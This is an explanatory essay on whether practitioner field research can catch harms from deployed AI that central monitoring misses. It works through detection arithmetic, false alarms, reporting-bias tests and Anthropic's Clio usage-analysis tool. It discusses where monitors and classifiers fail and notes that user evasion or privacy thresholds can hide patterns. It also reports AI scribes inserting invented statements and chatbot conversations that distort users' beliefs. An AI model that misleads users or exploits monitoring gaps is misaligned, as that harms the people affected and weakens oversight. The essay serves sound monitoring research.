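# Can practitioner-led field research detect AI harms that central monitoring misses?

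## What practitioner research and central monitoring are

Practitioner-led field research and central monitoring are two ways to find out what harm an AI system does once people are using it. In practitioner-led field research, professionals who use the system with patients, pupils or clients choose a question about it, gather evidence in their own workplace and interpret what they find. In central monitoring, the system's developer, its vendor or a regulator watches it across many workplaces, mostly through data the system records automatically.

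A practitioner can notice an AI error that central monitoring misses, as in this imagined case. A social worker visits a mother at home and uses an AI scribe, a tool that records the conversation and drafts the official note. Back at the office, the social worker finds a sentence in the draft in which the mother says she has stopped taking her medication, which she never said. The social worker deletes the sentence and signs the note. The vendor's dashboard shows a completed session in which the recording uploaded, the draft came back within a minute, and the user approved it. That record is accurate, but it would give the vendor no reason to suspect a problem. Social workers have described invented text of this sort to interviewers.

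### Research by the people who do the work

Writers on method usually credit the psychologist Kurt Lewin with the term "action research". In 1946 he described it as comparative research on the conditions and effects of social action, meant to lead to more action, and added that "research that produces nothing but books will not suffice". *What is action research and how do we do it?* (Smith, 2017) describes the procedure as a spiral. A group examines an idea, finds out more about its situation, and settles on an overall plan and a first step. It takes that step, gathers facts about the result, and uses them to plan the next one, perhaps changing the overall plan. Some later writers found this too tidy, including John Elliott, who complained in 1991 that the model lets people assume they can fix their general idea in advance. The complaint also applies to research on AI. A team that sets out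 to learn whether an AI scribe saves time may discover halfway through that it should have been asking whose words end up in the file.

Lewin wanted researchers and practitioners to work together, but he did not hand the research over to the people under study. *Organizational participatory research*, a review of such collaborations, traces a "Northern" tradition back to him. The "Southern" tradition developed in Latin America and put the question of who controls the research first. Paulo Freire, a Brazilian adult educator, argued that literacy teaching should lead people to examine the injustices they live with and act on them. In Colombia in the early 1970s, the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda worked with a peasant association that was occupying large estates. The peasants took the lead in setting the research agenda, helped to interpret the data and used the results in their campaign, according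 to Participatory Methods' *The participatory research of Orlando Fals Borda*. Researchers returned the findings as workshops, radio programmes and graphic narratives suited to each audience's level of schooling. The equality between researchers and peasants was only ever partial, and both organisations behind the work had closed by 1975 amid conflicts within the left and with the association.

Participatory action research, the method that came out of this, still requires participants to have control over the research. Participatory Methods' *Participatory Action Research* describes participants agreeing the focus, shaping the questions, choosing how to collect data, playing a central part in the analysis and deciding what to do about the findings. Cornish, Breton and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory action research*, include leadership by people who experience the problem in their definition.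 For an AI scribe, those people are primarily the clients. A social worker can be certain that a sentence is invented and still have little idea how it would have affected the mother had it stayed in. Research led by practitioners therefore differs from research led by the people they serve, even where both are local.

Practitioner inquiry is the tradition that puts the professional in charge, and it is strongest in teaching. Lawrence Stenhouse, a British curriculum specialist, made the classic argument for it in *The Teacher as Researcher* (1975). He held that any proposal for better teaching is a hypothesis, and that each teacher has to test it in their own classroom, because every classroom is different. He conceded that this would take a generation of work and a change in teachers' working conditions.

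*Teacher Research as a Way of Knowing* (Lytle and Cochran-Smith, 1992) uses the term "teacher research" only for systematic and intentional inquiry by teachers into their own work. This means that the teacher plans the inquiry and has an ordered way of gathering and recording information. Stenhouse's short definition of research, in *What Counts as Research?*, adds that the inquiry must be made public. The social worker who deletes one false sentence has met none of these conditions, so noticing the error does not yet count as inquiry. How good an inquiry must be before anyone should trust it is a separate question.

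One example in Lytle and Cochran-Smith shows a full cycle. A teacher named Fecho, working at an urban high school, held one-to-one conferences with his students about their writing. He filmed some and disliked how many students sat and waited for him to ask the questions and fix the text. So he asked what happens in these conferences over a school year and whether it changes. His evidence was tapes, transcripts and interviews with about thirty students. One of them said the conferences had led him to take second looks at his writing for other classes. Fecho concluded that he had to resist his students' reliance on his expertise while staying alert to their needs, and that he had to keep watching the tapes. A social work team could run the same cycle on a scribe. It might ask how often drafts contain statements nobody made, check twenty drafts against the recordings, discuss the errors, then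 change how it reviews drafts and check twenty more.

Stenhouse also discussed the alternative of his day, interaction analysis, in which an observer sat in the classroom and assigned each event to one of a fixed set of categories. The best-known scheme, by Ned Flanders, had ten, such as "lecturing" or "asks questions". Critics whom Stenhouse cites granted that this was an efficient way to find out what is normal and how one teacher compares with colleagues. But the categories assumed formal lessons. When two researchers tried them in open classrooms, where teachers and children talked privately, much of the talk did not fit. Sorting millions of conversations with an AI system into preset categories is efficient for the same purposes, but it has the same problem when conversations don't fit the categories.

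### Four degrees of practitioner control

People apply "practitioner-led" to studies in which practitioners did very different amounts of the leading. Four labels keep them apart.

| Degree | Who chooses the question | Who gathers the evidence | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner-led | Practitioners | Practitioners, sometimes with researchers they invite | Practitioners |
| Shared lead | Practitioners and researchers | Both | Both |
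| Researcher-led | Researchers | Researchers, by interview or observation | Researchers |
| Report-only | Whoever designs the reporting form | Practitioners, one incident at a time | The body that receives the reports |

The labels simplify a six-position scale by the education researchers Kathryn Herr and Gary Anderson. *An ongoing discussion about validity and quality in action research* (Mat Noor, Jhee and Kamarudin, 2023) summarises the scale, which runs from the insider who studies their own practice to the outsider who studies insiders. Herr places that last position outside action research. Filing an error report is not on the scale because the person who files it is not doing research.

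Projects that outsiders start and insiders later join are hard to classify. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), for example, describes five workshops over a twelve-month deployment of RadPlan, an AI tool for planning radiotherapy, with oncologists, physicists, administrators and the dosimetrists who calculate radiation doses. Staff drafted the questions they wished someone had asked before the tool arrived, and they helped build the study's framework. The workshops also produced ideas such as regular planning drills with the AI switched off. Staff shared the lead in interpretation, but it is less clear whether they shared it in choosing the question, so calling the project "shared lead" is generous.

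Much of the evidence called practitioner-led is researcher-led or report-only. Participatory AI projects in general also tend to give people less power than the label suggests. *The urban right to AI* (2026) uses Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which ranks participation by how much power people get. It places many AI initiatives in the ladder's "tokenistic" middle because they survey users or hold a single consultation, and nobody has to act on the answers. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), which maps participatory AI projects, counts influence only where there is some evidence that people's input changed a decision. The research institute Data & Society set out to adapt participatory action research to assessing the effects of algorithms, but its team reports in *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) that it often had no final say in outcomes, and that one product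 changed drastically twenty minutes before the first workshop.

Giving practitioners less control over a study does not make its evidence worse. Laycock Pedersen and Nikulina (2021), in *Understanding researcher positionality using the insider-outsider continuum*, point out that insiders have to work hard to see what their own group takes for granted, while outsiders come to it fresh. A team that has used an AI scribe for a year may no longer notice that its notes have started to sound alike. But an interview study can report only what its researchers asked about or let people raise, so the absence of a harm from its findings is weak evidence about whether practitioners would have found that harm themselves.

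### What central monitoring involves

The data a company logs depends on the product. For a scribe, the telemetry (data a system records automatically about its use) might include the time and length of each session, any technical errors, the recording or transcript, the draft, the user's edits and a rating. This is too much for people to read in full, so companies use classifiers, programs that label each session, for example by topic, or flag a possible breach of the rules. Dashboards show the labels and counts as rates over time, so that a sudden change stands out.

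These tools work well for events that leave a mark in the data, such as a crash, but an invented sentence in fluent prose leaves no mark unless someone compares it with what people said. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of "ground truth", a reliable record of the right answer, among the main barriers to monitoring. User ratings may not fill this gap. One expert consulted for the paper expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A social worker with more notes to sign may well delete the invented sentence without leaving a rating.

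Access to the data is also uneven. The firm that trained the underlying model often does not know how people use it unless the firm that built the product shares that information. Logs may contain personal data that companies cannot lawfully share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. When staff use a personal account for work, their employer may see none of that use. "Central" therefore refers to how broad the view is, and no single organization sees everything.

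Rao and colleagues' report for the US standards agency NIST (AI 800-4, March 2026) is the nearest thing the field has to a common vocabulary. It defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system, continuous or not, once the system is at least partly in operation. This includes field studies, which the experts consulted for the report repeatedly asked for guidance on. Central monitoring is the part of this activity that a developer, vendor or regulator carries out across many sites.

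The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, including whether it is transparent to them and its output is of high quality.
- Security: where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it meets laws, standards and guidelines.
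- Large-scale impacts: its wide downstream effects, under the question of whether it promotes "human flourishing".

The authors acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, the invented sentence is a functionality failure, but whether a tired social worker catches it depends on human factors.

The authors developed the six categories by drafting a set from 23 papers, with suggestions from three language models, and then testing and revising it in three online workshops in April and May 2025. Two reviewers coded the workshop comments, and the set of papers grew to 87. The reported attendance is over 250, but the figures for the three sessions (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216.

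Human factors made up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of what the literature covered, while security made up a smaller share. The authors suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored, which fits the specific gaps they list. Monitoring gives little insight into what users intend, how they change their behaviour around a system, or who they are. One participant wanted to know whether the users were children, doctors or people in elder care, because that "changes the stakes". The comparison is loose, however, because the authors counted individual quotations from the workshops but counted papers with at least one relevant excerpt from the literature. The participants were also specialists in AI monitoring, such as academics, evaluators and staff of companies that deploy AI. NIST calls them practitioners, but they were not there as nurses or teachers, and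 they mostly see human factors from a distance.

### Harm, detection and what it means to miss something

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025), following Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, defines an AI harm as a setback to the interests of a person or group caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system. An error becomes a harm only when it causes such a setback. The false sentence about medication harms the mother if it stays in her file and someone relies on it, but a social worker who removes it in time has caught an error and prevented the harm. Studies often count errors and harms together, which makes their totals hard to compare.

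To detect an AI harm, people must notice it, record it and trace it to the AI system. In the imagined case, the social worker noticed the false sentence and knew where it came from, but made no record. If the vendor's tool logs edits, the vendor has a record of the deletion among thousands of others made for tone or length, but nobody there has noticed the harm. In that case, the social worker and the vendor have together met all three requirements, but the harm remains undetected because neither has met all three alone.

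"Missed" can also mean that a harm was never recorded, because nobody noticed it or whoever did said nothing, or that it was recorded in a complaint, an incident form or a support ticket and nobody acted. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about the second failure as well, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" More field research or better classifiers can help with unrecorded harms, but not when a vendor has received, read and closed a ticket. Such a case is also no evidence that central monitoring could not have detected the problem.

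To show that central monitoring missed a harm, someone has to know that the harm occurred, and that knowledge usually comes from practitioners. A study that takes a list of harms practitioners found and looks for each one in the vendor's logs can show that some are missing from the logs, but it cannot count the harms that practitioners also missed.

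## What each method can observe, and how many cases it needs

Before anyone can trace a harm to an AI system, somebody has to notice the harm and record it. Suppose a team uses the system in n encounters with clients. Let p be the chance that an encounter involves a harm, s the chance that a practitioner notices the harm, and r the reporting rate, the chance that somebody records a noticed harm where others can find it. One encounter then produces a record with probability p × s × r. If the encounters are independent, the chance that the team ends up with at least one record is

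1 − (1 − psr)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that one encounter produces no record. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that none of n encounters produces a record.

Twenty social workers making 200 visits each would have 4,000 encounters. If 1 in every 1,000 involves a harm, the team should expect about four harms. If practitioners notice 30% of them (s = 0.3) and record half of what they notice (r = 0.5), the chance that they record at least one is about 45%. A structured study, in which staff check every draft against the recording and log every error, might raise s to 0.8 and r to 1, which would raise the chance to about 96%. These values of s and r are illustrative, though researchers have measured both in experiments and audits.

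| Conditions | s | r | At least one record | At least two records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.3 | 0.5 | 45% | 12% |
| Better recording only | 0.3 | 1 | 70% | 34% |
| Better noticing only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% | 48% |
| Structured study | 0.8 | 1 | 96% | 83% |

The last column matters because a manager can easily dismiss a single record as a glitch. Even two records don't count as a detection until someone traces them to the AI.

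Veterinary epidemiologists use the same arithmetic. In *Quantification of the sensitivity of early detection surveillance*, Cameron, Meyer and colleagues (2020) split a farmer's detection of foot and mouth disease into six steps, from an animal showing signs to a positive laboratory test. The least likely step is the farmer calling a vet, at 70%, and multiplying all six probabilities gives 62.5%. Farmers watch nearly every herd nearly all the time, so after accounting for coverage, their reports would catch about 61% of first outbreaks. In another example, a weekly survey of poultry barns detects disease in 95% of the infected barns it tests, but it tests only 100 of 233,770 barns, so its overall sensitivity is 0.029%. The exact figures mean little, because the inputs are vets' impressions and the authors' experience, and the examples involve different diseases. The example closest to central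 monitoring, a program that scans data from all 300 barns of a pig company, has the highest sensitivity, at 85%. But those data include deaths and clinical signs, and the telemetry from an AI scribe may contain nothing comparable.

A 2025 analysis of an Australian pest campaign, *Eradication of Yellow Crazy Ants, Anoplolepis gracileps Smith, from Lismore*, estimates that an official survey alone had a 0.9% chance of finding a single remaining nest. Including the chance that residents would notice and report it raised the estimate to 57.4%.

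Independence is the formula's most doubtful assumption. An average noticing rate of 0.3 could mean every team catches three harms in ten, or that three teams in ten catch everything and the rest catch nothing. In the second case, the chance that a randomly chosen team has a record falls from 45% to 26%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) gives a reason to expect something like the second case. People who look for rare things tend to answer "no" too often, and people who work under similar conditions can make the same mistakes. A second reader from the same office may therefore add less than the formula predicts. Asking several offices would be better, since an attentive one would probably have two or more records.

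### What finding nothing rules out

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warns surgeons who report no complications that the true rate may not be zero. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events in n cases.

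After 4,000 encounters with no recorded harm, then, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 4,000, assuming the team would have noticed and recorded every harm. If only 15% of harms reach the file, as in the "ordinary work" row above, the upper limit rises to 3/(4,000 × 0.15), or 1 in 200. That is the same limit the team would get from 600 thoroughly checked encounters with no harm.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of exactly that size on Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developer employs several of the paper's authors. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had labelled them. They found none in which a user at risk of suicide or self-harm went without crisis information, so by the rule of three, such failures could occur in up to 0.5% of conversations. But only six of the 600 conversations involved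 such a risk, and six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%. A larger audit of 20,000 conversations, in which software chose what the clinicians read, found three failures, all involving self-harm. A random sample of 600 would have had only about a 9% chance of including any of those three.

Developers have the same difficulty when they test a model before release. A model that gives ten thousand harmless responses in a test could still give 300,000 harmful ones in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to address this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by estimating how likely each test request is to produce a bad response, even if it hasn't yet produced one, and extrapolating from the highest of these probabilities. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, but only for kinds of behaviour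 they had already chosen to look for.

### Why a larger log may not help

For a vendor with millions of sessions, s is the chance that a harm leaves a recognisable trace in the telemetry. If nobody compares an invented sentence with the recording, s is zero, and the formula gives zero however large n is.

When some harms leave a trace and others don't, a large log can also give a precise wrong answer. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys about Covid vaccination with official counts. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A poll of about 1,000 people stayed close to the official figure. The authors write the error as a product of three factors:

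error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it, N is the size of the population, n is the number of responses, and σ is how much people's answers vary. With roughly 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32 and σ is about 0.5. A correlation of only 0.011 then produces an error of 17 percentage points. The authors calculate that in April 2021 the survey estimated vaccination no better than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. User ratings of an AI scribe could mislead in the same way if annoyed users are the most likely to leave a rating.

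*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply in defence of the Facebook survey, accepts that size does not guarantee accuracy but argues that such surveys remain useful for following trends and comparing places. For these uses, it estimates the effective sample at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. This matters for monitoring because a vendor often wants to know whether a rate changed after an update, not what the rate is. But a trend is reliable only while the bias stays the same, and the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 points in May. Its ranking of states, however, improved over the same spring, from hardly matching the official ranking in March to matching it fairly well by May.

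### Harm at one site and bias across many

Pooling cases from many workplaces can hide a context-specific failure. Suppose an AI scribe garbles drug names spoken in one clinic's local dialect, and this harms 10 of the clinic's 200 patients, or 5%. If the vendor serves 2,000 clinics of the same size, those 10 are only 0.0025% of the vendor's patients.

If ordinary errors also harm 1 patient in 1,000 everywhere, the vendor should expect about 400 such cases. Chance alone would commonly move that number up or down by 20, so ten more would not stand out. At the clinic, ordinary errors would account for only 0.2 of a case, so ten would stand out. The vendor could also detect this excess by counting cases clinic by clinic, provided the harm left a trace. Privacy rules sometimes prevent such counts. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that summarises conversations with Anthropic's Claude in clusters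 and discards any cluster drawn from too few accounts or conversations. This protects users, but it could also remove a pattern confined to one small clinic.

Detecting a small bias, by contrast, takes many cases. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of 617 care records from a London council. Several language models summarised both versions at six length settings. Google's Gemma used the word "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman had "subsequent health complications". Because councils allocate care according to need, women could receive less of it. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Both models date from 2024.

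Nobody in a single office could establish that bias by reading summaries. The word "unable" appeared about 10 times per 100 summaries for men and 7.5 times per 100 for women. If an office read 100 of each, the word would, by chance, appear at least as often for women as for men about three times in ten. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between 10% and 7.5% by the usual statistical standard, the office would need about 2,000 summaries for each sex. A vendor has that many, but a large log would not settle the question either, because the men and women in it have different needs. Rickman could attribute the difference to the model only because the paired records were identical except for sex. Detecting a harm that is visible only in aggregate therefore takes a designed comparison as well as many cases.

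### False alarms

When harms do leave traces, a classifier can search for them across every session, but when harmful sessions are rare, most of its alerts will be wrong. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity), and 1 session in 1,000 is harmful. Of 100,000 sessions, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless sessions, which is 999. So only 90 of its 1,089 alerts, about 8%, are correct.

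Rates this low do occur. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At such rates, small measurement errors can also produce more false flags than there are real cases. A vendor that took the share of flagged sessions in the example as its harm rate would report 1.09% when the real rate is 0.1%. If specificity fell from 99% to 98%, the reported rate would nearly double with no change in harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives a similar warning about the company's own estimates of rare mental health emergencies.

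A second check removes most false alarms but misses more harmful sessions. If another classifier, equally accurate and making unrelated errors, reviewed the 1,089 alerts, about 89% of the sessions flagged by both would be harmful. But the pair would miss 19 of the 100 harmful sessions, compared with 10 for the first classifier alone. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) uses a similar layered design to save money, in which a cheap screen selects conversations for a language model to judge. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the screen cut the number of calls to the judge by 97.1%. According to the paper, tests on outside data like this generally cannot establish how many cases the system misses. The system also measures risky patterns in what the AI writes, and it is not yet known whether those patterns predict harm to users.

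People usually do the final check, so their time limits how many alerts can be reviewed. In the Ash audit, a language model judged each conversation four times. At first, clinicians reviewed any conversation that the model flagged at least once and the app's own safety classifier missed. That produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so Stamatis and colleagues raised the threshold to three flags out of four. In the random sample of 600 conversations, about 1% involved a risk of suicide or self-harm, and six of the model's eleven alerts at this threshold were correct. If only 1 in 1,000 conversations had involved such a risk, about 11% of the model's alerts would have been correct.

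A practitioner who remembers the visit can often dismiss a false alarm in seconds. But practitioners also make errors, such as blaming the scribe for a sentence a colleague typed.

### Testing which groups appear too often in reports

Pooling staff reports combines local observations with a large number of cases, but nobody knows how many harms go unreported. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that can work without that number, by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed to the system.

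Suppose 10% of a council's clients speak through an interpreter, but 17.5% of the reports about a scribe concern them, so they are overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. Either the scribe harms them more often, or harms to them are more likely to be reported. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the rate of reports divided by the rate of harms. A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. It can be calculated by dividing the group's overrepresentation by the ratio of its report-to-incidence ratio to the average. If the interpreter group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, which means the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than the average client.

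To put the same result in counts, suppose there are 10,000 clients and 200 reports, 35 of them about the 1,000 clients who use interpreters. If there is one report for every two harms on average, there were 400 harms, a rate of 4%. For the interpreter group, the highest ratio the assumption allows is 1.25 times the average, or 0.625 reports per harm. At that ratio, the group's 35 reports represent 56 harms among 1,000 people, a rate of 5.6%, which is 1.4 times the average.

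Reports arrive one at a time, and checking after each one makes a false alarm more likely. One version of the test limits this risk by using imaginary bets. For each group, it starts with a stake of 1 and bets, report by report, that the group is overrepresented. If the group is not overrepresented, the stake should not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. With 29 groups, raising an alarm only when a stake reaches 290 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%.

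Dai and colleagues ran this version on the actual sequence of US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination in 2021. Set to detect groups overrepresented at least twofold, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst affected. But Dai and colleagues had selected only reports that mentioned myocarditis, so the method showed who was most at risk of a condition chosen in advance. They suggest that case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted a database administrator to look for it.

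The second example used real US mortgage data but simulated the reports. The harm was a refused loan for an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and applicants were divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. In one simulation, applicants with healthy ratios were the most likely to report a refusal. With the threshold at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after 638 reports on average, and the true relative risk of the flagged group averaged 1.70. Raising the threshold to 1.8 increased the average wait to about 16,400 reports.

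The guarantee holds only if the assumption about reporting is true. If the interpreter group's report-to-incidence ratio were 1.75 times the average, its overrepresentation would not be evidence of extra harm. In another mortgage simulation, the applicants in the worst financial shape reported most, and one group's ratio reached 2.7 times the average. With the threshold at 1.6, a faster version of the test raised its first alarm after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups' true relative risk averaged only 1.05. The betting version took 1,688 reports and still flagged groups with an average relative risk of 1.71. The betting version's result is encouraging, but it was not guaranteed, since 1.6/2.7 is well below 1.

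Underreporting does more damage because it raises no alarm to question. If a scribe harms one group twice as often as average, but harms to that group are half as likely to be reported, the group appears in the reports in proportion to its size. This could happen to clients who seldom complain or whose social workers have no time to file reports. The test also takes longer to detect problems in small groups. Someone could treat each clinic as a group, much as Dai and colleagues suggest for batches of a medicine, but a problem at a single clinic would take especially long to show.

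Reporting behaviour can also change during the test. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a 2025 study of US drug reports, describes how reports rise once a side effect becomes known and, separately, how they climb just after a drug's launch and then fall. The database also lacks the number of people taking each drug, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Dai and colleagues' test needs each group's share of the exposed population, which for an AI scribe means knowing which clients' meetings it recorded.

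### Which harms each method could reveal

Experience with medicines suggests that no single method will cover every harm. *Information about ADRs explored by pharmacovigilance approaches*, a 2009 review of how researchers find adverse drug reactions, argues that studies built to test a specific hypothesis seldom find unknown reactions. Designs that rank lower as evidence are better at finding them, though case reports are often anecdotal. For AI, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that some harms are too diffuse or private for anyone to report, and that finding them takes surveys and AI providers' data. Harms that appear in none of these sources stay uncounted, although comparing two overlapping lists of harms can give an estimate of how many are missing from both.

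The table assumes that practitioners have time to look and that vendors may lawfully examine the data they hold.

| Type of harm | Practitioners at one site | Reports pooled from many sites | Centrally held usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or failed upload that loses a record | Yes, at their own site | Yes, but slowly | Yes, quickly and everywhere |
| Invented sentence in fluent prose | Yes, if they remember or check what people said | Yes, if staff report it | Only by comparing drafts with recordings |
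| Failure tied to one workplace or local group | Yes, often from a few cases | Yes, if reports name the site or group | Only if it leaves a trace and someone counts by site or group |
| Small bias across many cases | No, too few cases | Only if people suspect bias and report it | Yes, with group labels and a fair comparison |
| Rare but severe harm | Unlikely to meet a case, but likely to recognise one | Yes, if reporting is good | Yes, if it leaves a trace, with many false alarms |
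| Harm that appears months later, such as a refused service | Only if they still see the client | Sometimes, if someone makes the connection | No, unless someone links usage to outcomes |
| Private harm that the person hides | Seldom | Seldom | Sometimes, if the person confides in the AI |
| Slow change in practitioners' own writing or judgement | Hard to see from inside | Rarely | Partly, for changes in wording |

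## What developers find in usage data

A monitoring classifier detects only what it was designed to detect, a limitation it shares with fixed categories in classroom observation. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that summarises clusters of conversations, partly to address this limitation. Staff look through the clusters for things they did not expect. Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but most of the research done with it uses the older name.

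### From conversations to clusters

According to *Clio*, the tool first records attributes of each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns, which Anthropic calls "facets". Ordinary code can count the turns, but a language model has to read the conversation to describe its topic. The tool then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and groups the embeddings into clusters with a standard algorithm called k-means. A model reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary for it. Finally, the tool arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings, which analysts can explore on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

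Analysts who use Clio for research see only the clusters. Clio has several privacy measures, including a minimum cluster size, which could hide a problem at one small clinic. The models that write the summaries are told to leave out private details, and a final automated check removes any cluster that still contains private information. Anthropic defines private information broadly enough to cover facts about a village of 100 people or a business of 15. An audit of the results from 5,000 conversations found no private data in the clusters.

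For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. In principle, this would let them find a local failure, such as an AI scribe garbling drug names at one clinic. But they use it to look for users who break the rules, which the clinic has not done.

### What Clio caught and what it cannot see

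According to Anthropic's announcement of *Clio*, in September 2024 the tool exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Many of the accounts had asked Claude for keywords on the same topic, but no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The abuse was visible only across accounts, so nobody at a single workplace could have found it. Clio also led staff to accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and to a group that used one elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play.

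Anthropic also used the tool to check its existing classifiers. A model scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and staff compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, staff found that the classifiers often missed sexual content when a user asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But the comparison treated the model's scores as correct, so it would not reveal harms that both the model and the classifiers missed, which might include an invented sentence in a plausible case note.

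Nearly all these successes concern misuse by users, not errors that hurt the people those users serve. This is because the tool analyses conversations and cannot show what people do afterwards, a limit that *Clio* acknowledges. The privacy measures also remove detail. The tool needs many similar conversations to form a cluster, so it is no use for finding a single extreme case. It also cannot prove that a harm is absent, because a mistake in the analysis or a user's deliberate evasion could hide one. For these reasons, the paper recommends combining the tool with user surveys, qualitative studies and assessments of real-world impact.

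### Potential harm in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, used the tool to look for harm to users in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It assessed whether the conversations could leave people "situationally disempowered", which it defines as holding false beliefs about their situation, making value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values.

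A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the severity of each of the three kinds of potential harm in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI. In tests against human labels, the first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of the human label. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it accepts a rating of "moderate" for a severe case.

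Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, and severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on healthcare and wellness, but in below 1% on software development, which made up some 40% of all use. An overall average would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for the personal subjects that bring people to a clinic or a social worker.

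The study mostly measures potential harm because a transcript seldom contains enough evidence to establish actual harm. To tell whether someone acted against their values, the researchers would need to know both the values and the act, but privacy rules limited them to single conversations. They draw an analogy to a doctor, who has the power to mislead a patient because the doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. Whether the patient is harmed depends on how the doctor uses that power.

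Users sometimes revealed what had happened. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted for them, then came back to say "it wasn't me". In 0.048% of conversations (about 720), the study found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% (about 270), it found signs that they had taken actions they regretted. These are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Most users who had adopted a distorted belief still held it.

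In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. The share fell well below average only where users had acted or judged against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings can therefore help developers find harm that users recognise, but can mislead them about harm that users don't notice. A social worker might likewise approve a draft because it confirms a mistaken first impression of a family.

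### Outside researchers and missing workplaces

In August 2026, Anthropic published early results from the newest log studies, which three outside groups designed themselves, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May. A Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. Users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude wrote. An Oxford team studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is estimating how much time programmers save. None of these results cover what happened to the people affected by the work.

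The researchers could not read the conversations either, so they could not easily tell when a badly worded question had put conversations into the wrong categories. They first tested their questions on WildChat, which contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there later gave misleading results. Anthropic withheld one question's entire output from the Oxford team because it suspected that the wording had skewed the model's answers.

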